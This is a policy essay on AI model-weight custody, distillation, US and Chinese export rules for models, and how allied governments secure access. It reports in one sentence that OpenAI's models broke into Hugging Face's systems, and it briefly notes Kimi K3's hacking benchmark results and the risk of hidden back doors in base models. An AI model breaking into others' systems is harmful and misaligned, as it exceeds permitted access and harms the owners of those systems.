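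Keeping every copy of the weights in Texas would not prevent distillation. A government worried about distillation would have to regulate hosted access, for example by making developers verify customers and look for groups of accounts that send related queries. Distillation requires a good base model and chips for training, so the concern is mainly with companies and states. A small group would find it easier to download an open model.

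### Proposals to restrict open models

The dispute over distillation led American officials to consider restricting Chinese open models. Lawfare expected the administration to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which requires a licence to export American goods, software or technology to them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. In July these were only threats. Listing Moonshot could make it harder for the company to buy American chips, but would not by itself stop Americans from using weights it had already published.

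A ban on using Chinese models would go further. The Atlantic Council asks how it would apply to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or to a version hosted in Europe. The start-up funder Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies opposed such a ban in a letter, citing a survey in which nearly half of the founders used open models in their products. Cybersecurity teams also use open models. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open model because hosted models had refused the work.

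OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, argues that open models discourage investment in frontier development. Truth on the Market replies that he misunderstands how markets create value. Ball's argument is somewhat plausible, since a company will spend less on training if a competitor can soon give away an equal model, but OpenAI would obviously benefit if the argument were accepted. A writer for Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but wants their developers to have the same duty to reduce risks as anyone else.

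The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving leading American developers the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would regularly publish capable models that had passed independent risk evaluations. The developers now keep even their older models closed, partly for fear of distillation. The proposal would deliberately give up custody of those models while keeping it for the newest ones, which makes sense if a closed model's advantage is short-lived.

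### How long does the advantage last?

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in July CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released about six months earlier. If the same gaps applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an open equivalent would appear between December 2026 and February 2027. A developer may have a model for months before releasing it, so its security team could have to protect the weights for longer than these gaps.

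The gap also varies by task. On 23 July, four days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute released a joint assessment of the model's hacking abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser-engine flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
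| Full network attacks completed in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The model scored 32 per cent overall on the browser benchmark, which evidently gives credit for partial progress, compared with 24 per cent for the previous best open model. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the table suggests.

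Closed models' lead over Kimi K3 in attacking a weakly defended network may be smaller than it looks. If Kimi K3 has a 10 per cent chance of success in each independent attempt, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, which is about a leading closed model's chance in a single attempt. But a test of ten attempts is too small to measure Kimi K3's success rate well, and the true rate could plausibly be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent. Repeated attempts also give defenders more chances to notice, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has found current models' attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect. The lead looks much larger for the browser flaws, because Kimi K3 never fully succeeded.

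Critics reply that keeping a model from foreigners does not preserve a national lead. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June letter to Anthropic and advertised that companies anywhere could download it. An August article in Just Security accepts that export controls may gain time, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI.

A delay may still be worthwhile. Anthropic says, in an account that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, that an early version of its strongest model found critical flaws in all the major operating systems and browsers. If defenders can use such a model six months before attackers can download an equally capable one, software companies can fix many of those flaws first. But defenders have to be allowed to use it, and the June letter ended access for many of them. Organisations also have to install the fixes, and many are slow to do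 so.

Developers of closed models can also stay months ahead for years if they keep improving their models. Each closed model loses its advantage when an open one catches up, but by then its developer may have a better one. A government that wanted to deny rivals the best model would therefore concentrate on the newest weights and relax the rules as a model aged. It could keep guarding an older model if that model had a dangerous capability that no open model could match.

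## How do other governments respond, and what rules do they set themselves?

China is the only country besides the United States whose companies train frontier models. Since BIS deleted the American controls on weights in November 2026, China has also come closer than the United States to licensing weight exports. Most other governments have no frontier weights to guard. They worry about losing access to foreign models and must decide how much they can afford to hold themselves.

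### China's draft, and the duty already in force

The Chinese government controls technology exports through a catalogue that it has expanded regularly since 2001. Companies may not export technologies listed as prohibited and need a licence for those listed as restricted. Officials added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its US assets to an American company, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). In April 2026 the state planning agency also ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that had moved to Singapore, according to Mint's *Beijing meets Alibaba & ByteDance, mulls curbing overseas access*.

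In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had discussed a broader measure with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which would limit foreign access to the country's best models (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026)). The limits might cover open-weight as well as closed models, but it was unclear if or when they would take effect, according to Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies*. Two weeks later the Financial Times reported talks about limiting foreign downloads of weights (The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026)), but none of these discussions changed the law.

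On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. They also ordered companies to register any export of these technologies from that day on, including exports already under way. The registration duty is in force, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), but the bans and licences are still proposals. Comments closed on 15 November, and Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, describes the list as a draft whose final scope the government has yet to settle.

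Under the draft, a developer would need a licence to export a model's weights, key checkpoints, source code or architecture if the model meets any one of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) examines the tests in detail.

- **Training computation of at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.** No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth as much.
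- **At least 2 trillion parameters.** Kimi K3 and three other Chinese models pass this test. It suits developers who are short of chips and build very large models that use only a few of their experts for each token, which keeps the operation count low. But a developer could also stop at 1.9 trillion.
- **A place in the world's top ten** for overall performance, specialised abilities, volume of use, safety or training efficiency, among other things. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, so a popular but mediocre model might count.

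A separate test concerns the training data. Developers could not export models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and would need a licence for those trained on "important data", whose leak might endanger national security or the economy. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal points out in *技术出口目录修订* ("Revision of the technology export catalogue", 2026) that these restrictions could apply even if the data never left China. One exception covers models whose training data was no more than 0.1 per cent important data, if they meet several other conditions. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would allow up to 15 billion tokens of important data.

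The Chinese ministry said that hosted access to a restricted model is not an export, a question that Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic left in dispute. The table shows how the draft would treat different ways of taking a restricted model abroad.

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign customers through an API, app or website | No control |
| Runs the model in its own data centre abroad | Export, with an automatic licence possible |
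| Installs it on another company's machines abroad | Export, with an ordinary licence needed |
| Publishes new weights for download | Probably an export, with an automatic licence possible |
| Passes on weights that are already public | No control |

The draft relies on who owns the foreign data centre, much as the American rule of January 2025 did, and is equally weak against seizure by a host state.

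The treatment of open weights in China's proposed export rule could prove more important. American law left developers free to publish a model that they could not have exported privately. The Chinese ministry exempts technology already in the public domain and promises automatic licences for open-source work, which would let exports "proceed upon registration", according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. If developers have to register before first publishing a model, officials will know about releases in advance and could later stop approving them automatically. ChinaTalk thinks the current registration form may already be a sign of this, because it covers exports made without a contract. It also thinks developers have a reason to publish their largest models before the rule becomes final.

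### What other governments said and did

Within days of the June shutdown, President Macron of France objected to Washington being able to "turn off the switch" overnight. He was speaking at a G7 summit lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to National Law Review, he said such power would hurt the American companies as well as the economies that build on their models. In India, a commentary in Mint described the order as a sign that models had become strategic assets. The commentary also called it paradoxical to shut foreign researchers out of American laboratories that owed their lead partly to global talent.

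The EU, Britain and India were already paying for their own AI capacity before June. The EU aims to raise €200 billion through its InvestAI programme, partly to build four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each, under European-led consortia. The buildings and operators would be under European law, but the chips would still be imported. India supports models such as Sarvam, which its developers trained on Indian languages for uses like health and education. Woodward and Rogoyski say the aim is to be useful in India, not to match frontier models.

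Britain has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British companies is training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts. At the efficiency assumed earlier for H100 chips, it would take about two years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and frontier models would have advanced by then.

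South Korea has set the strictest condition on how a national model is made. It reportedly dropped Naver, one of its largest internet companies, from its national programme for relying on pre-trained components that were not independent. Under a condition like this, a Korean company that fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen in Seoul and kept every copy there would be rejected, even though it would satisfy any rule about location. Other programmes accept foreign base models. Singapore's main national model now uses a Qwen base, and so does K2 Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates.

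The Korean condition adds little to custody of the weights, because Alibaba cannot recall weights that a Korean company has downloaded. It does more to ensure that Korean engineers can train the next model if Chinese companies stop publishing theirs, and it reduces the risk of inheriting a hidden back door. These programmes attach conditions to public support and don't appear to require other companies to train or store their models domestically.

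### Testing Woodward and Rogoyski's layers

Woodward and Rogoyski think that countries with little AI capability cannot realistically train frontier models. The computation needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, so a determined state can build last year's model. By then, however, the leaders have a better one. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend six cheaper layers of protection. Most of the costs in the table are their rough estimates.

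| Layer | What the state gets | Cost | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access | A promise | Political concessions | The developer or its home state |
| Control over inference | Machines under its own law | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Nobody abroad, though chip suppliers could refuse replacements |
| Open-weight models | Custody of a working copy | Download free; a few million dollars to adapt each model | Nobody, once it has a copy |
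| Pooled regional capability | A share in someone's custody | $3–5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips | The partner that hosts or pays for it |
| Talent and testing | People who can run and judge models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Employers who hire them away |
| Basic cyber security | Systems that are harder to attack | Varies widely | Nobody abroad |

Access guarantees are the only layer that offers the newest closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. If Britain had had such an agreement in June 2026, the Commerce Department would have had to consult London before writing to Anthropic, and might have exempted British users. But Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it might have blocked British users anyway. If the department had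 ignored the agreement, Britain could have demanded compensation but could not have restored access to Fable.

A guarantee of access would be stronger if it came with a copy of the model. The developer could store encrypted weights in Britain and arrange for the British government to receive the key if access ended. The American government could then no longer withdraw a model it considered dangerous, so it would probably agree to this only for older models. A right to buy a fallback would be less demanding, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest including one in deals for American hardware and models.

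Governments also differ in what they can offer in return. The Netherlands has ASML, the leading maker of machines for producing advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC's chip factories. Kenya has cheap geothermal power, which is useful to a data centre company but easier to replace than either. Smaller states would gain more from bargaining together than from sharing computers.

Control over inference means having machines in the country that can run capable models for the government, hospitals and power companies. The machines alone don't give the state custody of a model. If the state runs a closed model on them under licence, the developer may be able to disable it or refuse updates, depending on the contract and the hardware. If it uses an open-weight model instead, it can keep running the model without the developer. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. At an assumed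 $40,000 each, they would cost about $2.6 million, so a budget of tens of millions could pay for several clusters of that size, with their buildings, power and staff.

An open-weight model is a reliable fallback only if the state keeps its own copy. A ministry that uses Kimi K3 through an American hosting company could lose access if the United States banned Chinese models, as American officials considered doing in July. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise storing the weights locally and regularly practising the switch from a hosted model. A stored copy becomes outdated, though, and the Chinese draft shows that getting newer ones also depends on a government's permission. Based on the gaps measured in 2026, the stored model would start several months behind the best closed models and fall further behind every year without a new release. It would be good enough for sorting security alerts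 or reviewing code, but perhaps not for finding flaws before an attacker with a better model does.

Pooling resources makes large machines affordable but gives more than one government influence over them. In 2026 the Emirates financed a supercomputer in India that uses American chips. In a dispute, India could keep it running, but the Emirates could refuse to fund the next one and the United States could refuse to supply the chips. Pooling is safer for EU members because they share courts and a common market, but a member without a gigafactory would still depend on a member that has one.

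Talent and basic security don't give a state custody of any weights, but the other layers depend on them. A state that can't evaluate a downloaded model doesn't know whether to trust it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that for a country short of money, a pound spent on security for essential services almost certainly buys more protection than a pound spent on training models. This seems right, because the AI-run attacks seen so far mostly exploited old weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords.

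The American government has reached similar conclusions about its own dependence on developers. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells American national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control over the systems that rely on those models.

### How far does the satellite comparison hold?

Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite having been a US ally for decades. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that when one state controls a service everyone depends on, even its allies build duplicates, because they never fully believe its assurances.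 They think assurances are even less credible for AI, because the private companies that own the models also answer to shareholders and creditors.

The comparison holds best for motives. Europe paid for Galileo without first suffering a GPS shutdown, whereas American allies did suffer an AI shutdown in June 2026. Both controls were also blunt. The weakened GPS signal affected American drivers and sailors as well as everyone else, and the order against foreigners also cut off Americans' access to Fable.

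The comparison with Galileo is weaker as an argument for building a domestic alternative. Once Galileo could locate a receiver accurately, it did not need rapid improvement to remain useful. The cost of training a frontier model, however, has grown by between 2.4 and 3.5 times a year. At that rate, a European developer that caught up in 2027 would have to pay several times as much in 2028 to stay level. Galileo also took many years to build and began offering services only in 2016. A country that waited that long for its own frontier model would remain exposed in the meantime.

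However, a country worried about losing access to a closed model can download an open one and have it running within weeks, for a tiny fraction of what Galileo cost. Developers of closed models therefore face competition sooner than GPS did, but the open models are somewhat worse, and nearly all the best ones come from China.

### What the nine partners promised

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates at a meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. An American official expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week (News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). France was not among the signatories or those expected to sign. Asked about the agreement,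 a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

The declaration never mentions model weights. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), calls safeguarding sensitive technologies "a shared endeavor" and defines them as including goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. To qualify, their theft or illicit transfer must also seriously threaten the participants, for example by giving a hostile actor a military advantage. The theft of frontier weights would surely meet that condition. It matters little whether weights are software or knowledge, since the definition covers both. It is less clear whether a finished model is part of a supply chain or the product at the end of it. A model that engineers use to train its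 successor, or that a hospital's software depends on, could reasonably count as an input.

Even if the declaration covers weights, it sets no rules on where or how anyone must keep them. It creates no licences, penalties or inspections. The signatories agreed to set up working groups, and one of the five proposed groups would deal with AI security and resilience, which might produce specific rules for weights. The partners also didn't get a guarantee of access. The preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but nothing in the text would have prevented the June letter or required the Commerce Department to warn its allies first.

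### Will customers leave, or will allies accept the terms?

*Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, a mid-2026 article in The American Conservative, argues that restrictions redirect foreign demand to competitors rather than removing it. Alternative suppliers then gain users, feedback and compatible software, which help them improve, and they tend to survive after the restrictions end. The article allows for limits on military uses and hostile governments, but argues that American AI should be indispensable everywhere else.

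There is some evidence that customers will switch. In mid-2026 Chinese models handled about 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. But OpenRouter's users chose a service that makes switching easy, and Chinese models are much cheaper, so the figure doesn't show how many customers left because they feared an American shutdown. Large companies with long contracts probably move more slowly.

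The argument is stronger against restricting access than against keeping weights at home, because a developer that serves all its customers from servers in Texas would mainly lose those that need local processing or want a model nobody can switch off. China's draft would protect weights in roughly this way without restricting online sales. If the United States and China both adopted such rules, customers who insisted on holding a new frontier model could not get one from a rival supplier and would have only older or smaller open models to choose from.

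Supporters of custody can argue that allies will accept strict terms in return for reliable access. The Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in exchange for a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Chiara Spina, a professor at the business school Insead, told The National that the country's competitive advantage would lie in extremely safe data centres. An allied government that shares this view may welcome guards, audits and limits on outgoing data as selling points.

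The Emirates got chips and buildings on their own territory, which give them some leverage if relations sour. A promise of remote access would give an ally no such leverage, and after June 2026 the ally would have good reason to doubt it. Allies will probably accept that the newest weights stay in America if they can hold something useful themselves, such as an older model on their own machines or a sealed copy with a shared key. If they are offered only a promise, they have the same reason to pay for an alternative as Europe had when it built Galileo.
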